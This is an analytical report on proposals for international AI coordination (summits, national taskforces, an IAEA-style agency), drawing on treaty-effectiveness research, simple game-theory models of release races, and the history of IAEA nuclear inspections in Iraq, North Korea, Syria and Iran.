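# International conferences, taskforces and agencies for AI: what the record of the IAEA and other bodies shows about effective coordination

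## What is proposed, and what counts as effective coordination

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt by governments, often with companies, to agree on how to test the most capable AI systems, how to report accidents and when to hold a system back. In 2026 it became a subject for heads of government. That autumn, 135 leaders raised AI at the high-level week of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Four days earlier, US President Donald Trump had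 told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as ABP Live's *APEC Summit* reports. With many proposals but little agreement, it matters which arrangements would change what governments and companies do. Most AI arrangements are too new to judge, so the best available evidence is the record of older bodies in nuclear energy, aviation, finance, the environment and weapons control, which have been running for decades.

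### A summit, national taskforces or an agency

A summit is a periodic meeting of governments, sometimes with companies, that issues declarations and has little or no permanent staff. Governments have held a series of them on AI since 2023. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted one meeting on 9 November 2026, and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the outcome as a shared commitment of policy makers, researchers and developers. Leaders of nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), publishing their non-sensitive test findings in a standardised format, and sharing information on serious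 incidents. Before the end of the month, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said 17 states and 10 developers supported it, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

A summit offers speed and reach. Prime ministers and chief executives signed the same text on the day they met, and no parliament had to ratify it. But nobody has the job of checking afterwards whether the signatories comply. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call has no means of enforcement. Neither the United States nor China appears on the Dutch government's list of signatories.

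A taskforce is a small national or international expert body that works on one problem and reports to governments. Under the proposal for AI, each country would have a taskforce, or a standing institute that does the same work, and would bring its findings to the summit. The United States has built part of this arrangement. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the group's charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. On 3 December, members of the taskforce met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The companies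 agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

No summit can do this sort of work. A national body has close ties to intelligence agencies and regulators, and it can draft rules that its own government can enforce. But it has no authority abroad, and the Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, not to any international meeting. If thirty countries each set up a taskforce and tested models in their own way, nobody could compare the results. The signatories in Paris saw this difficulty and recognised a role in making methods and results more comparable for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the government institutes that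 test AI models.

An agency is a permanent international organisation with its own staff, budget and legal mandate. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent for "superintelligence" in spring 2023. The idea returned in September 2026, when 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Verification means checks by an outside party with access to facilities, materials or records.

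An agency mainly adds continuity. Its inspectors can return every year, hold confidential records under one set of rules and keep working whether or not the next summit host is interested. But establishing an agency does not guarantee that it will have inspectors. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). China describes its purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance, which falls well short of a mandate to enter data centres. Agencies are also slow to create. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex* judged in 2024 that negotiating and ratifying conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, also objects to giving one agency a broad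 remit, because autonomous weapons, surveillance and economic development require different expertise and an agency responsible for all of them would take on every dispute among its members.

Governments can adopt more than one form. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicts a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. It divides their work into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI and protecting collective security. A form that suits one function may be useless for another. Explaining why requires a measure of success and an account of why governments fail to cooperate.

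### Output, compliance and effectiveness

Suppose a town puts up a sign limiting traffic to 30 km/h on the road past a school. The sign is the town's output. Compliance is driving within the limit, say 95 drivers in 100 passing at 30 km/h or less. Effectiveness is the change the sign causes, such as how much more slowly people drive, or how many fewer children get hurt, than on the same road without it.

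Compliance rates can overstate or understate a rule's effectiveness. If a sign sets a speed limit of 30 on a narrow road full of potholes, 94% of drivers may have driven below 30 before it went up, so 95% compliance afterwards would mean the sign had almost no effect. If the same sign on a wide road brings typical speeds down from 55 to 38, it has done a lot of good even though nearly everyone is still breaking the limit.

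An international body's outputs are declarations, standards, test methods and recommended practices, which are easy to count. Compliance is harder to measure, but a patient observer with access can usually establish it. Effectiveness is the hardest to measure because it depends on an estimate of what governments would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. Commitments can also be drafted so that compliance requires almost no change in behavior. In the Paris Call, frontier developers agree to support independent evaluation of their models "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could do without changing anything. The same developers commit to mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training, and how much this achieves depends on how many of them lacked such a mechanism before signing.

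Voluntary membership makes the estimate harder still. Suppose the town, instead of putting up a sign, invites 1,000 drivers to sign a pledge to keep to 30, and 200 do. Before they signed, cameras caught 6% of those 200 speeding. A year later, cameras catch 5% of the signers and 40% of everyone else. The gap between the two groups is 35 percentage points, but if nothing else on the road changed, the pledge accounts for only about one of them. The other 34 came from who chose to sign.

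The selection effect is the error of crediting an agreement with good behaviour when most of its members would have behaved well anyway. International agreements are very prone to it, because governments choose what to join and those that find the terms easy have the least reason to stay out. Researchers can compare each member's conduct before and after joining, or compare members with non-members that looked similar beforehand, but both methods can mislead. A government may join because it has just changed its policy, which makes the agreement look like the cause of a change that came first. An agreement may also change the conduct of outsiders, for instance when a test format becomes the market norm, so comparing members with non-members understates its effect.

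### When an announcement is enough, and when it is not

Some agreements need no enforcement. For example, two governments might have to choose between two formats for reporting the safety tests of AI models. If they choose the same one, each can use the other's results and each gains 3, in arbitrary units. If they choose differently, each gets 0. If they picked by tossing coins, they would match half the time and average 1.5. Announcing a format raises that to 3, because a government that expects its partner to use format A would lose the whole gain by switching to B. This is a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by doing the same thing and nobody gains by deviating once it is agreed. Agreement is somewhat harder to reach if each government prefers its own format, with a match worth 4 to the one that gets its way and 2 to the other. They may haggle for years, but the agreement holds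 once they reach it, because the government that gave way would drop from 2 to 0 by leaving.

Now suppose each government must decide whether to delay the release of a new model for testing or to rush it out. If both delay, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it takes the lead and gets 5, and the other gets 0. When the other government delays, rushing brings 5 instead of 3, and when the other government rushes, rushing brings 1 instead of 0. Rushing is better either way, so both rush and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. This is a collaboration problem, because everyone gains from joint restraint but each gains more by breaking it alone. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs the prisoner's dilemma. A declaration in favour of delay does not change these numbers, so a government that has signed it still does better by cheating.

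Inspection can lower the expected payoff from rushing a release. Let p be the probability that inspectors detect a rushed release, and let s be the resulting penalty, such as sanctions or lost trade, measured in the same units as the payoff. The expected penalty for rushing is then p × s.

| What the government does | Its payoff if the other delays | Its payoff if the other rushes |
|---|---|---|
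| Delays | 3 | 0 |
| Rushes, no inspection | 5 | 1 |
| Rushes, with inspection | 5 − p × s | 1 − p × s |

When the other side delays, delaying is at least as good as rushing if 3 is at least 5 − p × s, which means that **p × s must be at least 2**. With a penalty of 4, inspectors have to catch at least half of all violations. With a penalty of 2 they have to catch every one, and with anything less than 2 even perfect inspection can't make delay the better choice. If the condition holds, rushing when the other side rushes yields −1 at best, compared with 0 for delaying, so delay is the right choice whatever the other side does. If p × s lies between 1 and 2, each government wants to rush when it expects the other to delay, and to delay when it expects the other to rush, so typically one delays while the other rushes.

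The threshold of 2 is the gain from cheating, 5 minus 3. A government that valued a lone lead in AI at 20 would hold back only if p × s reached 17.

The timing of detection also matters. The table assumes that a cheat keeps its 5 even after inspectors catch it. Suppose instead that they catch it early enough for the other government to release its own model, so that the cheat gets only 1, less the penalty. The expected payoff from rushing falls to 5 − 4p − p × s, and delaying is at least as good when p × (4 + s) is at least 2. With a penalty of 4, inspectors now need to catch only a quarter of violations, and with no penalty they need to catch half. Early detection can therefore substitute for punishment, which is useful where nobody can punish.

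For AI, both p and s look hard to raise. Nabil points out that nuclear energy depends on reactors and fissile material, while many of the inputs that limit AI are digital and easier to obtain. This suggests a lower p, although he grants that advanced systems also need large physical computing infrastructure, which inspectors could at least find. Somebody also has to impose s, and Trump's stance in Shenzhen makes an international penalty on US companies unlikely for now.

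Real agreements usually involve both kinds of problem. In the Paris Call, the standardised format for test findings is a coordination problem, and signatures may be enough to solve it. Pausing a model in training is a collaboration problem, because a developer that pauses falls behind rivals that continue. Incident reporting involves both, because companies gain from having common categories, but a company that files a report admits a failure.

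The model leaves out several things that could change its answer. The most important is probably that governments deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each government delays until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A government that rushes first gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later one, instead of 3 throughout. If it values each round at a fraction d of the previous one, delaying is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d) and rushing is worth 5 + d ÷ (1 − d), so delaying is worth at least as much when d is one half or more. Fairly patient governments could therefore sustain restraint without any outside penalty. They would still need to see what the other side had done, and the argument fails if a single release could settle the contest permanently.

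Reputation has a similar effect. A government that cheats on AI may be trusted less in trade or arms talks, which raises s without any agency imposing it. Within each country, ministries, companies and voters want different things, and an agreement may matter mostly by strengthening one of them against the others. Finally, nobody knows the payoffs. If governments came to believe that rushing an untested model alone was worth only 2, because the accident would hit them first, joint delay would hold without inspectors, and each would need only some assurance that the other was delaying too. A persuasive scientific assessment might lead them to that belief. But if they believed that the first country to reach some capability would win everything, no plausible inspection system could secure restraint.

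### Four questions for every case

What guidance did the body set, and how precise was it? Precision matters because nobody can be found in breach of a text that is vague enough.

Who followed it? A bare count of compliant members is less informative than the conduct of those for whom compliance was expensive.

The selection effect most distorts judgments about whether participants would have acted the same way without the coordinating body, and the answer is often a range or a guess.

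Coordination sometimes worked simply because the parties wanted to match each other. In other cases the cause may have been inspection, the threat of a penalty, money, technical help or pressure from markets.

For the Paris Call, a month after the signing, only the first of these has an answer.

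## What studies of many treaties and organisations find

A new body has no record, so a first estimate of its chances has to come from how often similar bodies have worked. Political scientists have tried to measure this for treaties and permanent organisations. The average results are discouraging, but they differ a good deal between policy fields, and no sample closely resembles the AI proposals.

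### Results by policy field

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Over ten years the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Steven Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Only about 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the estimates of separate studies. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier, quoted in the Nautilus article *Do International Treaties Work?*.

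*Most existing international treaties do not work*, Global Strategy Lab's summary of its own research, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. The research found no measurable progress overall in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, maritime matters and security). Of the four features of treaty design compared, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed able to improve results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference.

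The result for transparency is less surprising given that detection without a penalty deters cheating only if the other parties can respond by dropping their own restraint. In some of these fields they have no reason to. For example, a government that learns of torture abroad gains nothing by torturing its own citizens. Rivals in arms or AI could respond in kind, so transparency might do more in those fields than the average result suggests.

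Hoffman also reports that the team found much smaller effects when it measured from ratification, and none when it measured from a treaty's entry into force. The team concludes that successful treaties work more by spreading norms among governments than by imposing legal obligations. The results could also mean that governments sign treaties when they have already begun to change.

The main weakness is that the sample is small and was not chosen at random. It covers 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, or about one in 4,700, and researchers study treaties for which someone has collected data. Customs offices record trade closely, but governments hide some of their weapons, so a real effect on security may be harder to detect. Even with good trade data, economists have long disagreed over whether membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) increases trade. The finding on enforcement also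 needs some caution, because governments may put sanctions mainly into the treaties they already care about.

### Enforcement or management

Governments generally comply with the treaties they sign, which seems hard to reconcile with such weak effects. A dispute from the 1990s offers an explanation. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that governments comply well even though they are rarely punished for violations, and that most violations are not deliberate. A treaty may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or economic conditions may change beyond its control. They recommended clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency rather than sanctions, which are costly, can be imposed alone only by major powers, and risk starting a cycle of retaliation. Political scientists call this view the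 managerial school.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but deny that this shows enforcement to be unnecessary. Governments choose which treaties to write, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. The paper illustrates the problem with an imagined school board member, who finds that her district's orchestras make as few mistakes in concerts as others do, despite having lost 75% of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may simply have switched to easier pieces. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

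In their model, deeper tariff cuts require longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed cut deepens. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree on equal cuts. If one cheats, both return to full tariffs for a set number of periods. If the countries value each period at 0.95 times the one before, a 5% cut requires a punishment of two periods, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

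A government that cheats and loses the treaty's benefit for two periods loses 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 times the benefit of one period, so the threat deters any cheating that gains less than that. If it loses the benefit for ever, it loses 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 times the benefit of one period. For cuts above 37%, cheating gains more than even this permanent loss. This qualifies the earlier result that fairly patient governments can sustain a delay in releasing AI models. In that example, moderate patience was enough because cheating gained exactly as much as one round of joint delay was worth. Asking for a longer delay could increase the gain from cheating much faster than the benefit of the delay.

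Downs and colleagues cite arms control as evidence. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Both sides could comply while largely carrying out their existing plans. The later START agreement fits their argument less well, because it cut warheads by about 40% without enforcement provisions. They answer that the Soviet political system had since collapsed, so the old arsenal is a poor guide to what Moscow would have built without the treaty. That is plausible, but the thesis becomes hard to refute if its defenders can set aside counterexamples like this.

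Trade gives Downs and colleagues better support, because its rules deepened as enforcement grew stronger. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The WTO adopts rulings automatically unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments of the 1990s without this change.

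Some violations are also plainly deliberate. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each 20% larger than announced, which technical assistance would not have prevented.

Hoffman and colleagues' later results favour Downs on enforcement and count against the managerial school's hopes for transparency. But technical and financial help, a central part of the managerial approach, was not among the four design features they compared. The two camps disagree less about coordination problems, where punishment hardly matters, and mainly dispute how many important treaties deal with such problems.

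### Whether treaties constrain or screen

Governments choose which treaties to join as well as what to write in them, and this selection effect led to a second dispute, over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter. Members that accept the article agree not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which accepted this duty mostly kept to it, and she credited the legal commitment.

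Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the case to account for reasons for joining that do not appear in any dataset. For instance, a finance minister might privately favour open markets, which would lead the country both to accept Article VIII and to avoid restrictions. Von Stein built a statistical model that allows for such hidden causes and concluded that the commitment itself had little power to constrain. On this account, Article VIII mainly screened countries, separating those that would have kept payments open anyway from those that would not.

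Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract countries already inclined to comply and still change their behaviour. They also objected that von Stein's estimator depends on strong assumptions about how the hidden causes are distributed. Using matching, which compares countries that joined with similar countries that did not, they found a substantial effect, close to the one Simmons originally found.

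Neither method settles the question. Matching can only make countries alike in ways that researchers have measured, so the minister's private views could still explain the difference. Von Stein's model tries to account for those views, but it relies on assumptions that nobody can check directly. Competent researchers can get opposite answers even for a treaty with decades of data, so a claim that a recent AI declaration caused its signatories' good behaviour deserves very little confidence without evidence of what they planned to do before they signed.

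### Organisations that survive, and organisations that perform

A permanent organisation may still do little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. For each year she checked whether the organisation had met, and compared trade among its members with the amount predicted by the size of their economies and the distance between them. About 52% were alive, meaning that they met and their members traded at least as much as predicted. Another 38% were zombies, which operated but whose members traded less than predicted, and 10% were dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, founded in 1988, went eighteen years without a full meeting.

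Organisations were more often alive when their staff had real authority and their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay the US State Department gives its employees there. The Caribbean Community's secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana, where this supplement was 25% in 2007. A review commissioned by the Community found that it had trouble attracting candidates for senior posts.

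The weak point of Gray's test is that it judges organisations by trade. States belong to many trade agreements, and their trade rises and falls for reasons that no secretariat controls, so an organisation can pass the test without having achieved anything. It can also fail the test while doing useful work in other fields. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, freed little trade but became an effective peacekeeper. Gray has since proposed comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with those in its own past, which avoids relying on trade but comes no closer to measuring effectiveness.

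*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have ceased to exist.

Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, asked why some organisations perform better than others. He used ratings by the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments of whether 53 organisations met their goals, controlled their costs and answered to the people they served. He also scored each organisation's independence from its member governments on six points, including whether staff propose policies and draft the budget, whether members decide by majority vote, and how much of its money comes from sources other than its members. He scored independence twice, once from the founding rules and once from financial accounts and a survey of the organisations' heads.

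Organisations that were more independent in practice tended to perform better. Each additional point for independence in practice on the six-point index was associated with a score about 0.11 higher on a performance scale from 0 to 1. For independence on paper, the increase was only 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Almost four-fifths of the organisations scored differently on the two versions of the index.

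The World Food Programme (WFP) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), both UN food bodies, had nearly universal membership and about 4,000 staff each. Yet of the fifty organisations that Britain or Australia assessed, the WFP had the eighth-highest average rating and the FAO the fifth-lowest. The FAO's constitution lets its director-general propose policy and draft the budget, but in practice committees of government delegates do most of this. The constitution also provides for majority votes, but members nearly always decide by consensus, so any of them can hold up a decision.

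It is uncertain whether independence improves performance, because governments may leave successful organisations alone. Lall tested this by using the technical difficulty of an organisation's work to predict its independence, and the link between independence and performance remained. But the test assumes that technical difficulty affects performance only through independence, which he concedes he cannot verify. His data also cover a single period, and more than three-quarters of the organisations work in development, education, health, humanitarian aid or the environment. In a later book he kept his main claim, that states' narrow interests are the greatest threat to performance, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory*. The book extends his own research and is not an independent replication.

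### What the numbers imply for a new AI body

The relevant base rate depends on what governments want the body to do. Agreeing on a common format for reporting tests of AI models is a coordination problem, so the weak average effect of security treaties is little evidence about their chances. Gray notes that such problems may need hardly any bureaucracy. If governments instead want developers to hold back a profitable model, the poor record of treaties outside trade and finance is a better starting point, and Downs's model implies that penalties have to grow with the sacrifice.

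For an AI agency, Lall's results suggest spending less effort on the wording of its formal independence and more on who pays for it and who drafts its budget. Technical work would help protect its independence, since governments find it harder to overrule experts on questions that the governments don't understand. Lall also found that rich outside partners make organisations more independent of governments, provided that the partners share their aims. This route looks risky for an AI agency, because its obvious rich partners are the companies it would inspect. Even an independent agency would need governments to impose sanctions. Lall's sample can't show this limit because it consists mostly of aid bodies, whose staff can deliver food on their own.

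The base rate also affects how much to learn from good news about an agreement. As a rough guess for illustration, this example assumes that one in four demanding agreements changes behaviour. If 90% of effective agreements show high compliance, but so do 80% of ineffective ones because their terms are easy, a report of high compliance raises the estimated chance that an agreement is effective only from 25% to 27%. Evidence that a member gave up something important to it is more informative. If such evidence turns up for 60% of effective agreements and 10% of ineffective ones, it raises the estimate from 25% to 67%.

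Hoffman and colleagues pooled evidence on treaties, and Gray and Lall studied organisations with permanent staff, so their findings don't include a success rate for summits or national taskforces. The treaty figures could overstate or understate a summit's effect, because a declaration is weaker than a treaty but easier to revise.

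## The IAEA's inspections of nuclear material

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years, and its record is one of the longest on whether outside inspectors can hold governments to a promise of restraint. Its inspectors are good at checking declared material but weaker at finding what states hide. The response to a reported violation has depended mostly on whether the major powers agreed.

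### Technology in return for inspection

In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to a new international agency, which would pass it on for electricity, medicine and farming. His speech, "Atoms for Peace", led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. Under its statute, the agency must control the fissionable material it receives and ensure that the material is used only for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries preferred to sell directly to their customers, so the agency received little material and turned instead to inspecting what those customers had bought.

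The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made inspection a general requirement. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, it gets a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

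The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only where they volunteer for them. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in these states had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as their agreements allow. The system therefore does nothing to limit the largest arsenals. Other governments accepted this arrangement partly to get reactors and fuel, and partly because their neighbours would face the same inspections.

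Some of the technology offered to states as a reward also helps them build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that states receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Some of these states may have asked for help because they already wanted a bomb, so the link doesn't prove that the help caused the pursuit.

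### How inspectors check a state's accounts

Safeguards begin when a state declares its nuclear facilities and material and sends the agency the design of each plant, so that inspectors know where material could leave it. Originally a state could wait to send the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Under a later rule, it must send the first design information as soon as it decides to build, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

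Plant operators keep accounts of the material, and inspectors check these against their own counts and measurements. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a state to make one nuclear explosive. For uranium, the threshold depends on how much it has been enriched. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

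| Material | One significant quantity | Time within which inspectors aim to detect a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months if it is still in spent fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months if it is in spent fuel |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

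Some physicists think these thresholds are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer today could probably design one that uses less.

Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should have 60 kg left, but the inspectors measure 55 kg. The "material unaccounted for" is

50 + 200 − 190 − 55 = 5 kg.

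The gap may have an innocent cause, because plutonium sticks to pipes and instruments are imprecise. If the standard error of the whole balance is 2 kg, a plant that has lost nothing will still show a gap of 3.3 kg or more about 5% of the time. Inspectors who set the alarm level at 3.3 kg would investigate the missing 5 kg, and would have about a 99% chance of noticing if somebody took 8 kg.

In a plant 40 times as large, which receives 8,000 kg a year, the standard error would be 80 kg if it grew in proportion. The alarm level would rise to about 132 kg, and taking 8 kg would increase the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing. Drawing up the balance more often helps, but accounting alone cannot protect a plant of this size.

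Inspectors also try to detect movements of nuclear material directly. They put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras that record between visits. As long as the seals and recordings are intact, inspectors do not have to measure everything again at each visit. They also wipe surfaces with cloths and send these to laboratories, where a few microscopic particles can reveal that someone enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

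In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals, and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025.

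The agency does all this on a modest regular budget of roughly €400 million a year, more than a third of which goes to safeguards. It has about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, and many of them work on nuclear safety, medicine or other tasks. Closer inspection can depend on donors. The IAEA estimated that monitoring Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal and the stronger inspection rules that came with it cost €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions. If independence from members' money matters as much as Lall's results suggest, this reliance on donors is a weakness, because the states with most at stake in a finding may also be paying for the inspection.

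When inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 members, 13 with seats because of their advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected for two years (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). It can find a state in non-compliance by vote, so a single objector can't block a finding. Although the IAEA provides much of the chance of detecting a violation, it can do little more in response than withdraw its own assistance and suspend a member's privileges. For sanctions or force, the Board has to report the state to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto.

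### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT at the start, and throughout the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found no sign of diversion. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere in the country, and they discovered a weapons programme that employed thousands of people and had tried several methods of enriching uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had not visited because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

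The inspectors had done the job governments had given them, which was mostly to check declared material. Their agreements also allowed special inspections at other sites, but without outside intelligence they had little idea which sites to ask to inspect.

In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement for states. States that accept it also declare their uranium mines, manufacture of enrichment equipment, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places and take environmental samples there, usually at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at the site. An inconsistency between, say, a country's imports and its declared research can now prompt a visit.

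The protocol still does not let inspectors search wherever they like. Outside declared nuclear sites, they generally need a specific question to resolve, and the host may restrict what they see to protect commercial or military secrets. Work on a warhead that involves no nuclear material is largely outside their reach. Most seriously, a government planning to cheat can decline to join the protocol.

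According to the IAEA, it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had the protocol in force. For 75 states, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, a conclusion it can draw only if it finds no sign of undeclared activity. For another 92, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because its evaluation was unfinished (61 states) or the state had no protocol in force (31 states). It drew no conclusion for 15 states with little or no nuclear material. Their agreements follow a simplified 1974 text, which the Board judged a weakness in 2005.

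The strongest assurance therefore covered about 40% of states under safeguards, 27 years after the Board approved the protocol. Much of this shortfall poses little danger, since many of the states without the assurance have no reactor.

### North Korea and Syria

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The inspectors' samples indicated several operations over three years, so the country had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. In early 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

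Detection had worked well, but the response was weak. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 agreement with the United States then froze plutonium production for eight years, while inspectors monitored the freeze, in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. When that agreement collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and soon afterwards declared that it had left the NPT. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a weapon in October 2006, 13 years after the agency's first report. The freeze suggests that inspection can support restraint while both sides benefit, but it didn't prevent North Korea from leaving with its spent fuel and expertise.

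Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor in September 2007, before the IAEA had made any finding about the site. In April 2008 the United States published intelligence identifying the building as a nearly complete reactor. IAEA inspectors had not known about the site. They visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles that did not match Syria's declared stocks. Syria then refused further access. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. The Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

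President Bashar al-Assad's government never gave the agency the access it wanted. The government that replaced it after December 2024 agreed to provide that access, more because of the change of regime than because of the Board's finding.

### Iran

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. With the agreement of Russia and China, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

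In 2015 Iran agreed to restrict its nuclear programme and accept much closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. IAEA reports confirmed that it kept to the deal at first. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran then began to exceed the limits. The combination of detection, sanctions and sanctions relief had worked for a few years, which is the best evidence that a referral to the UN Security Council can change a state's conduct. But Iran lost most of the sanctions relief while it was still complying, which gave it less reason to trust a similar offer afterwards.

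In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency was also asking about uranium particles found at places Iran had never declared. In the preamble to its eventual resolution (IAEA, 2025), the Board complained that Iran had cleaned up locations and given no technically credible explanation. It also listed five earlier resolutions, the first from June 2020, in which it had asked Iran to cooperate.

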